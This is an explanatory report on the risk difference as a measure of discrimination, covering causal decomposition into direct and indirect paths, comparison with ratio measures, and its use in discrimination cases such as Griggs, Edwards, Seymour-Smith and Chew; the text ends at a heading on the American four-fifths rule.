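# The risk difference as a measure of discrimination, and its decomposition into direct and indirect causal effects

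## Discrimination, protected groups and causal graphs

The risk difference is the gap between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan, a job or a university place. If a lender approves 70% of its white applicants and 50% of its Black applicants, the risk difference is 20 percentage points. Lawyers, regulators and data analysts use such gaps to look for discrimination.

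Very different lenders could have the same approval rates for each racial group. At one bank, loan officers mark down applicants whom they see to be Black. At another, nobody sees or records race, but the scoring rule deducts points for certain zip codes, where most of the bank's Black applicants live. A third bank looks only at income, in a city where Black applicants earn less on average. Most people would judge these banks very differently, but if their approval rates were the same, their risk differences would be too. The rest of this report is about how to go from comparing the rates to identifying what produced them, which requires causal analysis.

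### What the law counts as discrimination

Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, define discrimination as an unjustified distinction between individuals based on their membership, or perceived membership, in a group. Under this definition, a landlord who turns away someone he wrongly takes to be Roma has still discriminated. A minimum voting age treats people differently by age, but it is not discrimination because the law expressly allows it.

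A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids unjustified distinctions. The list of attributes varies by statute. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights. The British provision on indirect discrimination does not cover public assistance, but it does cover sexual orientation, disability and gender reassignment, which the American act does not name. A protected group is the set of people who share the disadvantaged value of a protected attribute, such as women when the attribute is sex. Romei and Ruggieri use the term more loosely, for any group whose treatment an analyst is studying, whether or not a law covers it.

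Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of the protected attribute itself. US lawyers call its near equivalent disparate treatment. Romei and Ruggieri give the example of a restaurant that refuses to serve Roma people, and note that such cases are hard to prove because the complainant needs something like a sign on the door or a witness. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) cites one legal formulation of the test, which is whether a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have suffered the same fate. This test is causal because it depends on what would have happened to someone if one fact had been different, which counts of approvals cannot show.

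Indirect discrimination is the use of a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The nearest US term is disparate impact. Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers rules that apply to everyone but put people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is discriminatory unless the person applying it can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

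The best-known case concerns a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 Duke Power openly confined its Black employees there to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments that employed only whites. When the company ended that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. From July 2, 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, new employees also had to pass two aptitude tests to start in any other department. These requirements applied to Black and white workers alike, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of whites and 6% of Blacks had passed a set of tests that included some used by Duke Power. Neither pair of figures describes the company's own workforce,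 in which only 14 of 95 employees were Black.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the U.S. Supreme Court left that finding in place. The company had even offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted high school training. The Court still ruled against the company because the statute covered the consequences of a practice as well as its motive. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity", and the employer had to show that a requirement had a manifest relationship to the job. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted both requirements without meaningful study, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions without a diploma.

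Other rules with unequal effects can be justified. A transport company that hires only people with a truck-driving licence will turn away more women than men, since fewer women hold one, but its drivers need the licence to do the job. Such a need is called an objective justification or, in American usage, a business necessity. It can occasionally excuse a direct distinction as well, as when a film company wants a man for a male role. A gap in rates, however wide, therefore does not settle a claim of indirect discrimination, but it typically creates a presumption, and the defendant must then justify the practice that produced the gap.

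How much of this applies in the United States depends on the statute, and the rules for lending changed in 2026. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on credit, where federal regulations had provided for them since 1977. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes those regulations, concluded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the National Consumer Law Center, and opponents are challenging it in a federal court in the District of Columbia. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another suit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29. The Supreme Court is also due to consider disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute,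 according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

Disparate treatment in lending remains unlawful, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) points out that this includes using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic. A bank that selects zip codes to avoid Black borrowers still violates the Act, but on the CFPB's reading a bank that uses the same zip codes without that purpose would not, even if both banks have the same risk difference.

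### Drawing the causes

The lenders described at the start all fit into one drawing. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, use a toy model of loan applications with four variables: race, zip code, income and the loan decision. In a causal graph each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable is a cause of itself. Anyone who starts at race and follows the arrows can reach the loan by these routes:

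- race → loan
- race → zip code → loan
- race → income → loan

Each route is called a path. Zhang and colleagues treat the top path as direct discrimination. They count the path through zip code as indirect discrimination because they assume that nothing justifies the lender's use of zip codes. They regard the path through income as explained, because a lender can reasonably refuse someone who earns too little.

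Zip code and income have the same position in the graph, each with an arrow coming in from race and an arrow going out to the loan. The graph therefore cannot show that a lender may use one but not the other. The analyst has to make that judgement before calculating anything, using the sort of argument the justices had over Duke Power's diploma requirement. The legal categories also do not match the arrows perfectly. A bank that chooses zip codes in order to keep out Black applicants is guilty of disparate treatment, yet in the graph this discrimination appears on the indirect path through zip code.

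Leaving an arrow out of the graph assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. If the three paths above are the only ones, then income has no influence on where people live, which is hard to believe of most cities. Adding an arrow from income to zip code creates a fourth path, race → income → zip code → loan, which passes through one variable the lender is allowed to use and one it is not. The direct arrow from race to the loan represents every influence of race that bypasses zip code and income. That includes a loan officer's prejudice, but also the influence of race through anything relevant that the analyst forgot to include, such as credit history.

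*Griggs* has the same structure. Before 1965 an arrow ran directly from race to job assignment. The company then removed it, so far as the courts could tell, but an indirect path remained, from race to schooling, from schooling to the diploma and test scores, and from those to the job. The justices attributed the difference in results to the inferior education that Black employees had long received in segregated schools.

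### Mediators and confounders

Zip code and income are mediators in the loan graph, meaning that the protected attribute affects them and they affect the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim draw a similar graph for admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where an applicant's gender may influence the choice of department, which affects the chance of admission. This graph too may include a direct arrow from gender to the decision, and the dispute is over how much of the gap in admission rates is due to each path.

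A confounder is a common cause of the protected attribute and the decision, so it has an arrow pointing into the attribute. Suppose the region where people grow up influences both their religion and their schooling, and their schooling influences their income as adults. If a lender considers income, its approval rates will then differ between religions even if religion has no effect on anything the lender looks at. The path between religion and the loan decision runs backwards from religion to region, then forwards through schooling and income. A path can contain arrows pointing either way, but it is causal, and carries an effect of the attribute, only if every arrow points forwards from the attribute to the decision.

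With race or sex, it is harder to think of a common cause, and Zhang and colleagues assume there is none, reasoning that a protected attribute is an inherent part of a person. But a data set contains group membership as somebody recorded it. If loan files have no entry for race, an analyst may infer it from surnames and addresses. The address then influences the recorded race, and if the lender scores zip codes, it also influences the loan decision, which makes it a confounder of the two.

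Mediators and confounders can look alike in data, since both vary with the attribute and with the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited observations. Researchers usually have to determine the direction of an arrow from knowledge of how people come to live where they do and how lenders make decisions.

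### Observing a group and intervening on an attribute

Observing a group means selecting its members' files and counting the approvals. This also selects for the effects of membership, such as those on address and income, and for whatever led to membership in the first place. Intervening on an attribute means forcing it to take a certain value while every other mechanism keeps working. In the graph, the intervention deletes any arrows that point into the attribute and leaves the rest alone, so it can affect only variables downstream of the attribute.

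In the files with inferred race, the observed gap in approval rates can be large even though intervening on the recorded attribute has no effect. The approval rate is lower among files marked "Black", perhaps by the full 20 points, because the address affects both the mark and the decision. Overwriting the mark with "white" in every file would not change any decision, because the addresses would stay the same and the scoring rule never reads the mark.

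In the three-path loan graph, no arrow points into race, so this discrepancy cannot arise. If the graph is right, the approval rates an analyst observes in the two groups equal those that an intervention on race would produce. The intervention is imaginary because nobody can assign a race to an adult applicant, and there is serious dispute over whether it makes sense to speak of doing so.

Even an imaginary intervention of this kind would not distinguish the banks. Setting race to "white" for everyone would act through every path at once, changing what the loan officer sees, where the applicants live and what they earn. Zhang and colleagues describe a narrower intervention, in which the bank is told to treat its Black applicants as white while their zip codes and incomes stay the same. Approvals would then rise at the bank with the prejudiced loan officers but would not change at the banks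 that score only zip code or only income.

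## The risk difference and the measures it competes with

A risk difference requires only four counts: the number of people in each group who got the favourable decision, and the number who did not. Take again the lender that approves 70% of its white applicants and 50% of its Black applicants, and suppose that 600 white people and 200 Black people applied last year. The counts form a two-by-two table of group by decision, shown here with totals and rates:

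| | Granted | Denied | Total | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| White applicants | 420 | 180 | 600 | 70% |
| All applicants | 520 | 280 | 800 | 65% |

Let C stand for the protected attribute, with the value c- for the protected group and c+ for the comparison group. Let E stand for the decision, which is either favourable (e+) or unfavourable (e-). P(e+|c-) then means the probability of a favourable decision among members of the protected group, which here is 100/200, or 0.5. The risk difference, RD for short, is

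RD = P(e+|c+) - P(e+|c-) = 0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20

RD is positive when the protected group does worse and negative when it does better. It reaches 1 only if everyone in the comparison group gets a loan and nobody in the protected group does.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, compare it with three main rivals, all of which use the same four counts:

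| Measure | How to calculate it | Value for this lender | Value if there is no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | comparison group's approval rate minus protected group's | 0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Risk ratio | protected group's denial rate divided by comparison group's | 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67 | 1 |
| Relative chance | protected group's approval rate divided by comparison group's | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 | 1 |
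| Odds ratio | protected group's odds of denial divided by comparison group's | 1.00 / 0.43 = 2.33 | 1 |

The odds of denial are the number of denials divided by the number of approvals, which is 100/100 for Black applicants and 180/420 for white applicants. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the relative chance. A newspaper could truthfully report that the lender's Black applicants are 67% more likely to be denied than its white applicants, that they are 29% less likely to be approved, or that their approval rate is 20 percentage points lower.

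### Names and signs

In medicine, a risk is the probability of a bad outcome, and epidemiologists compare the risk among people exposed to something with the risk among people not exposed to it. Romei and Ruggieri trace most of the names in the table to epidemiology and biostatistics, though "relative chance" comes from research on employment discrimination. In discrimination analysis, the exposed people are the members of the protected group, and the bad outcome is denial. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore subtract denial rates, 0.50 - 0.30, which gives the same 0.20.

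The risk difference has several other names in machine learning. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls it the mean difference and gives "discrimination score" as another name. Plečko and Bareinboim call it total variation. It is the statistical parity difference in AIF360, an open-source toolkit for checking models for bias, and the demographic parity difference in *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a similar toolkit, Fairlearn. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses "Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels". AIF360 and several other tools also label the relative chance "disparate impact", which can be confused with the legal doctrine of that name.

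The sign convention also varies. AIF360 subtracts the comparison group's rate from the protected group's, so it would give -0.20 for this lender. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest, so its result is never negative and does not show which group has the lower rate. In one hiring test in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, the Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. Fairlearn's function would return 0.146 for these two rates whichever group had the higher one.

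An analyst must also know whether a "positive" prediction is favorable. Two of the models in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) predict whether a borrower will default, so the group with the higher positive rate is at a disadvantage.

### Percentage points and base rates

Because RD is in percentage points, it converts easily into numbers of people. Multiplying 0.20 by the 200 Black applicants gives 40, the number of extra loans they would have received at the white approval rate. None of the ratios gives that number without further information about the rates.

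RD also keeps its size when the analyst swaps "granted" and "denied", changing only in sign, from 0.20 to -0.20. The odds ratio changes from 2.33 to its reciprocal, 0.43. But the risk ratio changes from 1.67 to 0.71, which is a smaller gap because the reciprocal of 0.71 is 1.4.

A drawback of RD is that it ignores the base rate, or how common the favourable decision is. If one employer hires 50% of the men and 45% of the women who apply, and another hires 6% of the men and 1% of the women, both have a risk difference of 5 points. Yet a woman's chance of a job is nine-tenths of a man's at the first employer and only a sixth at the second. Not all ratios show this contrast. The ratio of women's rejection rate to men's is 1.10 at the first employer and 1.05 at the second, so by that measure the second treats women slightly more equally.

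Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for comparing the risks of bad outcomes as ratios. A one-point difference is negligible when two groups face risks of 51% and 50%, but when they face 2% and 1%, it means one group bears twice the risk. Than also points out that the difference can shrink while the relative disparity grows. If the protected group's denial rate falls from 40% to 15% and the comparison group's falls from 20% to 5%, the difference halves from 20 points to 10, but the protected group goes from twice the comparison group's risk to three times.

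Than concedes that negligible fluctuations can dominate a ratio when both risks are tiny, and sets a minimum for the denominator to prevent this. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), a study of how to estimate fairness from incomplete data, discards any scenario in which the ratio of approval rates exceeds 5, because such extreme values may indicate distributions that could not occur. RD, by contrast, always lies between -1 and 1.

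Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, found both problems in a test of AI models that answer questions about photographs of faces. On healthcare questions, the model InternVL3 gave an adverse label, such as "sick", in 0.9% of its answers about Black people and 0.1% of its answers about Asian people. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but the ratio is 9. Another model, LLaMA-3.2-Vision, gave adverse labels to 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio of 9 is unstable, though, because the test used 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, so 0.1% is about one answer in 1,026. A second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio.

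Khazaie and colleagues report both gaps and ratios, as medical researchers are supposed to do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the example of a drug trial in which the risk of prostate cancer was 25% in the control group and 20% in the treated group, a relative reduction of 20%. A fall from 5% to 4% would be the same relative reduction, but it would spare one patient in 100 rather than five. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials therefore recommend giving both kinds of measure.

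### How precise a risk difference is

If the lender's 800 applicants are a sample from a longer run of applications, some of the 20-point gap could be due to chance. For large samples, Romei and Ruggieri give a standard confidence interval, which at the 95% level is

RD ± 1.96 × √[ P(e+|c+) × P(e-|c+) / n+ + P(e+|c-) × P(e-|c-) / n- ]

where n+ and n- are the numbers of applicants in the comparison and protected groups. For this lender, the calculation goes as follows:

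- White applicants contribute 0.7 × 0.3 / 600 = 0.00035.
- Black applicants contribute 0.5 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.00125.
- The sum is 0.0016, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.04.
- The margin is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 0.078.

The interval therefore runs from 12.2 to 27.8 percentage points. If an analyst drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so another 200 Black applicants would narrow the interval much more than another 200 white applicants.

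With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from about -5 to 45 points. Although this interval includes zero, it would not show that the lender treats the groups equally, because a 40-point gap would be just as compatible with the data. The formula is also less reliable for samples this small because it uses a normal approximation. Statisticians have proposed corrections, such as adding a few imaginary cases to every cell of the table, and exact methods that avoid the approximation but take more computation.

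A narrow interval does not make a gap important. With millions of applications, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point could be statistically significant. The interval also does not account for errors in the data or show what caused the gap.

### Agreement on gaps, disagreement on their size

All four measures give the same answer on whether the protected group is approved less often. If it is, its denial rate is higher, so RD is above 0, the risk ratio is above 1 and the relative chance is below 1. The odds ratio is the risk ratio divided by the relative chance, so it is also above 1. The same steps work in reverse.

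They can disagree about which of two gaps is worse. Suppose the lender has two branches:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| White approval rate | 98% | 50% |
| Black approval rate | 92% | 30% |
| Risk difference | 6 points | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Relative chance | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Odds ratio | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Branch A looks worse by the risk ratio and the odds ratio, and branch B looks worse by the risk difference and the relative chance. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask which patients gain most from a treatment. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* examines the problem using deaths from COVID-19 and bankruptcies after melanoma treatment. If researchers compare relative risks, their answer can depend on whether they count good or bad outcomes. The paper also proves that if the ratios for good and bad outcomes both show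 a larger effect in the same subgroup, the risk difference and the odds ratio will too. The ratios conflict for the two branches, so the theorem does not settle which is worse.

Rankings matter because analysts often search for discrimination in many places at once. A bank may deny loans to men and women at the same overall rate while making it very hard for older women to get car loans. Pedreschi and colleagues describe software that compares the denial rates of a protected group and everyone else in many such contexts, then lists rules of the form "in this context, members of this group are denied credit". An analyst has time to investigate only the rules ranked near the top, so the ranking measure determines which possible cases of discrimination anyone looks at.

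Pedreschi and colleagues tried this on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 records of bank account holders classed as good or bad creditors. The protected groups were older people, foreign workers and women who were not single. They kept rules supported by at least 2% of the records and compared the top 1,000 rules under each measure. The top 1,000 by risk difference left out a rule with a risk ratio of 6.26, even though a ratio of 2.1 was enough to make the top 1,000 by risk ratio. It also included a rule with a risk ratio of only 1.4.

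The cut-off for the risk-difference list was 19.9 points. A rule with a risk ratio of 6.26 can fall below it only if the denial rate was under 4% in the comparison group and under 24% in the protected group. A rule with a ratio of 1.4 can exceed it only if those rates were at least about 50% and 70%. Ranking by risk difference therefore favours contexts where denial is common, and can miss those where it is rare for everyone except the protected group. Ranking by risk ratio had the opposite fault, because it left out a rule with a gap of 36 points and included one with a gap of just under 10.

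The risk ratio and the relative chance are both simple ratios of rates, but their lists of rules overlapped least of any pair. The risk difference was a much better substitute for the relative chance, and their lists were among those that overlapped most. Overlaps shrank quickly when Pedreschi and colleagues admitted rules supported by fewer records, so the choice of measure matters even more in a search for discrimination in small niches.

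The choice of comparator can also change the ranking. Some analysts compare the protected group with the average of all applicants, which is also an option in Fairlearn. For the lender with 800 applicants, this reduces the gap from 20 points to 15, because the Black applicants pull down the average they are compared with. In the German data, switching to the average produced a list that had few rules in common with the old one.

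### Which measure to prefer

Žliobaitė compared the measures on artificial data sets of 10,000 people, each containing a known amount of discrimination. Everyone received a random score. Žliobaitė then chose a fraction of the people and rearranged group membership within it so that the highest scores went to the comparison group. If the fraction was half, the data counted as containing 50% discrimination. The people with the highest scores overall then got the favourable decision, up to a set acceptance rate.

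The risk difference tracked the planted discrimination but understated it badly when the groups or decisions were unbalanced. If 90% of people belong to the protected group and 90% of people get a favourable decision, even the most extreme discrimination produces an RD of only 11 percentage points, because most of the favourable decisions must still go to the protected group. The ratios could indicate severe discrimination when favourable decisions were rare, even if the data contained almost no discrimination.

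Žliobaitė recommends the normalised difference, which is RD divided by the largest value it could take given the group sizes and the overall approval rate. If all 520 of the lender's loans had gone to white applicants, the white approval rate would have been 520/600, or 86.7%, and the Black rate zero. The normalised difference is therefore 0.20 / 0.867, or 0.23. Žliobaitė accepts the ordinary risk difference where groups and decisions are roughly balanced, and advises against ratios because they are hard to interpret and easily mislead.

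The experiment is inconclusive because its definition of discrimination favours the normalised difference. Rearranging a given fraction of the data produces, on average, that fraction of the largest possible gap, which is what the normalised difference measures. Someone who defined the amount of discrimination as the relative increase in a person's risk would have built a different test and probably preferred a ratio.

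Than and Žliobaitė agree that ratios can become very large when rates are low. Than sees this as a reason to use them, since a small gap can mean a heavy relative burden, while Žliobaitė sees it as a reason not to. They disagree partly about what matters. Women get five fewer jobs per hundred applicants than men both at the employer that hires 50% of men and 45% of women and at the one that hires 6% of men and 1% of women. Anyone who cares about the number of people affected should treat these gaps as equal. But at the second employer women lose five of every six jobs they would have had at the men's rate, and anyone who cares about the share of its opportunities a group has lost will find that far worse.

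### Current use in audits

Most research on software fairness focuses on fairness between groups, which the risk difference measures. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found this focus in 56 of the 95 studies it reviewed. The use of the risk difference has also spread beyond conventional yes-or-no classifiers. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025) applies it to generative AI as well, when a prompt asks a model to sort text into categories.

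One advantage of RD is that it can be computed without knowing which decisions were correct. Measures that compare error rates need that information, so a lender using one would have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Records of outcomes may also be biased, even where they exist. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that auditors need, uses the statistical parity difference for a model that predicts reoffending, because reoffending is usually measured by police re-arrests, which have a history of racial bias.

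Auditors still have to decide how large a risk difference is acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* calculates the difference in eight domains and treats anything below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but notes that this is a research convention, not a legal standard. A lender that approved 10% of white applicants and 1% of Black applicants would pass, because the difference is 0.09.

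## How courts and regulators use a difference in rates

A large enough gap in rates creates a presumption of discrimination, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The defendant can rebut it by disputing the figures, or can accept them and justify the practice. In Britain, section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 puts the burden of proof on the defendant once a court could infer discrimination from the facts.

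The UK Supreme Court considered how much a claimant has to prove in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. In 2010, occupational psychologists found that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, with a 0.1% probability that such a difference would arise by chance. The risk difference also depends on the white pass rate, and would be 30 percentage points if half of the white candidates passed and 6 points if a tenth did.

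Nobody knew why the pass rates differed. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to explain the difference, but the justices disagreed. Lady Hale pointed out that an employer who insisted on a high chess grade would put women at a disadvantage, even though there is no generally accepted explanation for their lower average grades.

A claimant alleging indirect discrimination must show a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, whereas direct discrimination requires a link between the protected attribute and the treatment. A gap in pass rates is good evidence that a test puts a group at a disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that an examiner marked people down for their race.

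### Choosing the people to compare

Before calculating any rate, the parties have to decide which people to compare, a group lawyers call the pool. Possible pools, according to Romei and Ruggieri, include the total population of a state for a case about jury selection, the labour force for one about hiring, and the applicants for one about loans. British law also requires that there be no material difference between the two groups' circumstances. Defendants often try to change the pool, for example by splitting a university's admissions figures by department, which can make a gap in rates disappear.

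The Supreme Court heard *Essop* together with the case of Mr Naeem, an imam employed as a prison chaplain. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service. Until 2002 the Prison Service hired Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaries. As a result, none of them had built up many years on the pay scale. In April 2011 average basic pay was £31,847 for Muslim chaplains and £33,811 for Christian ones.

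The Employment Appeal Tribunal excluded chaplains hired before 2002 from the comparison and found no indirect discrimination, because a Christian and a Muslim who had started on the same day with the same appraisals earned the same. This pool left out the people whose longer service caused the pay gap. The Supreme Court held that the comparison should include all the chaplains on the pay scale. Naeem still lost, because the Prison Service was already shortening the scale and the justices accepted that the scheme was justified while that change was under way.

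### Where the 5% figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues propose that an analyst should find discrimination when a causal effect exceeds a threshold set by law. As an example, they say that the 1975 British legislation on sex discrimination sets the threshold at a 5% difference. The *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, as originally passed, prohibited an employer from imposing an unjustified requirement on a woman, to her detriment, if the proportion of women who could comply was "considerably smaller than the proportion of men who can comply with it". It does not contain the 5% figure.

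This was the Act's definition of indirect discrimination. Zhang and colleagues first apply their 5% threshold to direct discrimination, which the Act defined without mentioning proportions.

The figure probably goes back to a remark in *London Underground Ltd v Edwards* (1998), a Court of Appeal case about a new roster for train operators. All 2,023 male operators could work the roster, as could 20 of the 21 women. The exception was Susan Edwards, a single mother. The rates were 100% for men and 95.2% for women, and London Underground argued that a gap of 4.8 points could not make the women's proportion "considerably smaller" than the men's.

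Lord Justice Potter agreed that a difference of "no more than 5% or thereabouts" was inherently likely to defeat a claim, but he refused to make this a rule, and Edwards won. Lord Justice Simon Brown observed that Parliament could have set a figure and had chosen not to. The Employment Appeal Tribunal later quoted both judges at length in *Chief Constable of Avon & Somerset Constabulary v. Chew* (2001).

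The judges gave several reasons for looking beyond the 4.8 points. It was common knowledge that about ten times as many women as men were bringing up children alone. The tiny number of female operators suggested that the job was already difficult or unattractive for women. The percentage was also sensitive to small changes in the number of women who could not comply, which favoured Edwards. One more such woman would have doubled the gap to nearly 10 points, while one man unable to comply would scarcely have changed it.

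Simon Brown was most struck that the roster had not disadvantaged any of the more than 2,000 men. If London Underground had picked a single operator at random to be disadvantaged, the chance of picking a woman would have been about 1%. This is evidence against coincidence, but one person is very little data, and the judges relied heavily on what they knew about childcare.

Earlier decisions had been inconsistent. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had upheld a finding in one case that 89.5% was not considerably smaller than 97%, a gap of 7.5 points, and a finding in another that 95.3% was considerably smaller than 99.4%, a gap of 4.1 points. Potter's 5% figure was a rough guide to which claims were likely to fail, and nobody suggested that every claim with a larger gap would succeed.

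### Seymour-Smith: one set of figures, several readings

Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in May 1991, after about 15 months. Both wanted to claim unfair dismissal, but since 1985 the government had allowed such claims only from employees with at least two years' service. They argued that this rule discriminated indirectly, because fewer women than men had worked long enough. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, compared the yearly percentages in *R v. Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith* (2000). The last two columns here follow from them:

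| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Risk difference | Women's qualifying rate ÷ men's | Women's non-qualifying rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 points | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 1988 | 73.4% | 65.6% | 7.8 points | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 points | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 points | 0.95 | 1.20 |

The 1985 gap looks modest when measured by who qualified, since women qualified at 89% of the rate for men. It looks larger when measured by who did not qualify, which was 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men. The first judges to hear the case put the ratio of these two percentages at 3:2, but it is closer to 4:3. One of them, Mr Justice McCullough, examined the non-qualifiers in detail and still concluded that the disparity was less than considerable.

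The Court of Appeal took the opposite view. It was impressed that in 1985 there were 370,000 fewer women in the qualifying group than predicted. Comparing women's qualifying rate with the average for all 18.73 million workers gives roughly that shortfall. If women had qualified at the men's rate, about 620,000 more women would have been in the group.

The House of Lords asked the European Court of Justice for the correct test. The two women proposed that any difference that was more than minimal should be enough if the statistics were significant, covered the whole workforce and showed a long-term pattern. The British government wanted to require a markedly different impact, and the European Commission favoured a test of statistical significance. The European judges kept the phrase "considerably smaller" and thought that the 1985 figures did not, on their face, meet it, but added that a smaller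 disparity could also count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period.

According to the European Court of Justice's press release *The Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Indirect Discrimination* (1999), national courts were to assess the size of the disparity, how long it had lasted and whether the statistics were valid. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European non-discrimination law, notes that the separate European Court of Human Rights has also lowered its threshold for members of minority groups.

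The case then returned to the House of Lords, where the judges split three to two. Lord Nicholls placed the figures "in borderline country", but thought that a gap of this size across the whole national labour force, lasting from 1985 to 1991, was too important to dismiss. Lords Goff and Jauncey agreed. Lord Slynn, supported by Lord Steyn, replied that it would be odd to find no discrimination in 1985 but find it in 1991, when women's relative position had slightly improved. The question was so close that one judge seems to have changed sides late. Nicholls was in the majority, but his published opinion still describes his view as different from the majority's.

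Slynn's objection is strong. In *Edwards*, Potter had said that the "considerably smaller" test should exclude both marginal effects and gaps due to unreliable statistics or chance. Seven years of similar figures make chance a much less likely explanation for an 8-point gap, but they do not make the gap any larger. The majority's answer makes more sense if a disadvantage to women is more serious the longer it lasts.

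The government won in any event. The two-year rule was meant to encourage employers to recruit, and all three majority judges accepted that the government could reasonably have expected it to help. Reports had found only that small percentages of employers thought employment protection might inhibit recruitment, and nobody had shown that the rule created jobs. The Court of Appeal had rejected the justification for lack of such proof, but Nicholls thought the European Court's reply showed that this standard was too strict. He added that a government must monitor a rule that proves to disadvantage women, and must do so more diligently when the disparity is greater. He did not think that six years was yet too long to have kept this rule.

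### Chew: a gap of 2.26 points

Ms Chew won her claim the following year with a much smaller gap. She was a police officer and single mother who wanted to work part-time. Her force, Avon and Somerset, required part-time officers to follow their district's shift pattern, including evenings and weekends. Nurseries opened only in the daytime on weekdays, and her former partner had the children one weekend in five.

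An employment tribunal found that at least 10 of the force's 435 women could not comply with the requirement, compared with 1 of its 2,581 men. On these figures, 97.70% of women and 99.96% of men could comply, a difference of 2.26 points. The Chief Constable appealed, arguing that such a small difference could never satisfy the 1975 test.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that 2.26 points would not have been enough alone. It upheld the decision because of other evidence:

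- The count of 10 women was a minimum, since others might have left the force or be coping only with great difficulty.
- The difference was statistically significant, and it had an obvious explanation in women's greater responsibility for childcare.
- The force did not apply the requirement uniformly, and in Chew's own district, where a superintendent enforced it strictly, the gap was wider.

In that district, 1 of 31 women could not comply, compared with none of 243 men. The count rose to 3 women and 1 man if it included officers who managed only with difficulty. Among officers on 24-hour duty alone, 1 of 19 women could not comply, or 3 of 19 if those who managed with difficulty were included. The gap therefore ranged from about 3.2 to 15.8 percentage points. The appeal tribunal held that more than one pool could be legitimate and that the first tribunal had been entitled to consider the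 district as well as the whole force.

Across the force, women's rate of compliance was 98% of men's, but a woman was about 59 times as likely as a man to be unable to comply. The exact ratio is unreliable because only one man was unable to comply. Still, the comparison shows why a test limited to percentage points could miss a burden that fell almost entirely on women.

The force had already failed to justify the requirement and did not appeal on that point. A new draft policy had dropped the requirement. A neighbouring district employed several officers who did not comply with it, and there was no evidence that this had made it harder to keep enough police on duty.

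A European directive of 1997 referred to a rule that disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. In 2003 Britain amended its legislation to follow the test in newer directives, which was whether a rule put a group at a "particular disadvantage". The Equality Act 2010 extended this wording to everything it covers. Lady Hale wrote in *Essop* that it was inconceivable that the later definitions were meant to restrict the concept of indirect discrimination, so a claim like Chew's should be no harder to win today. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of automated recruitment in the UK, found no hard statistical threshold in either statute or case law.

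### The American four-fifths rule

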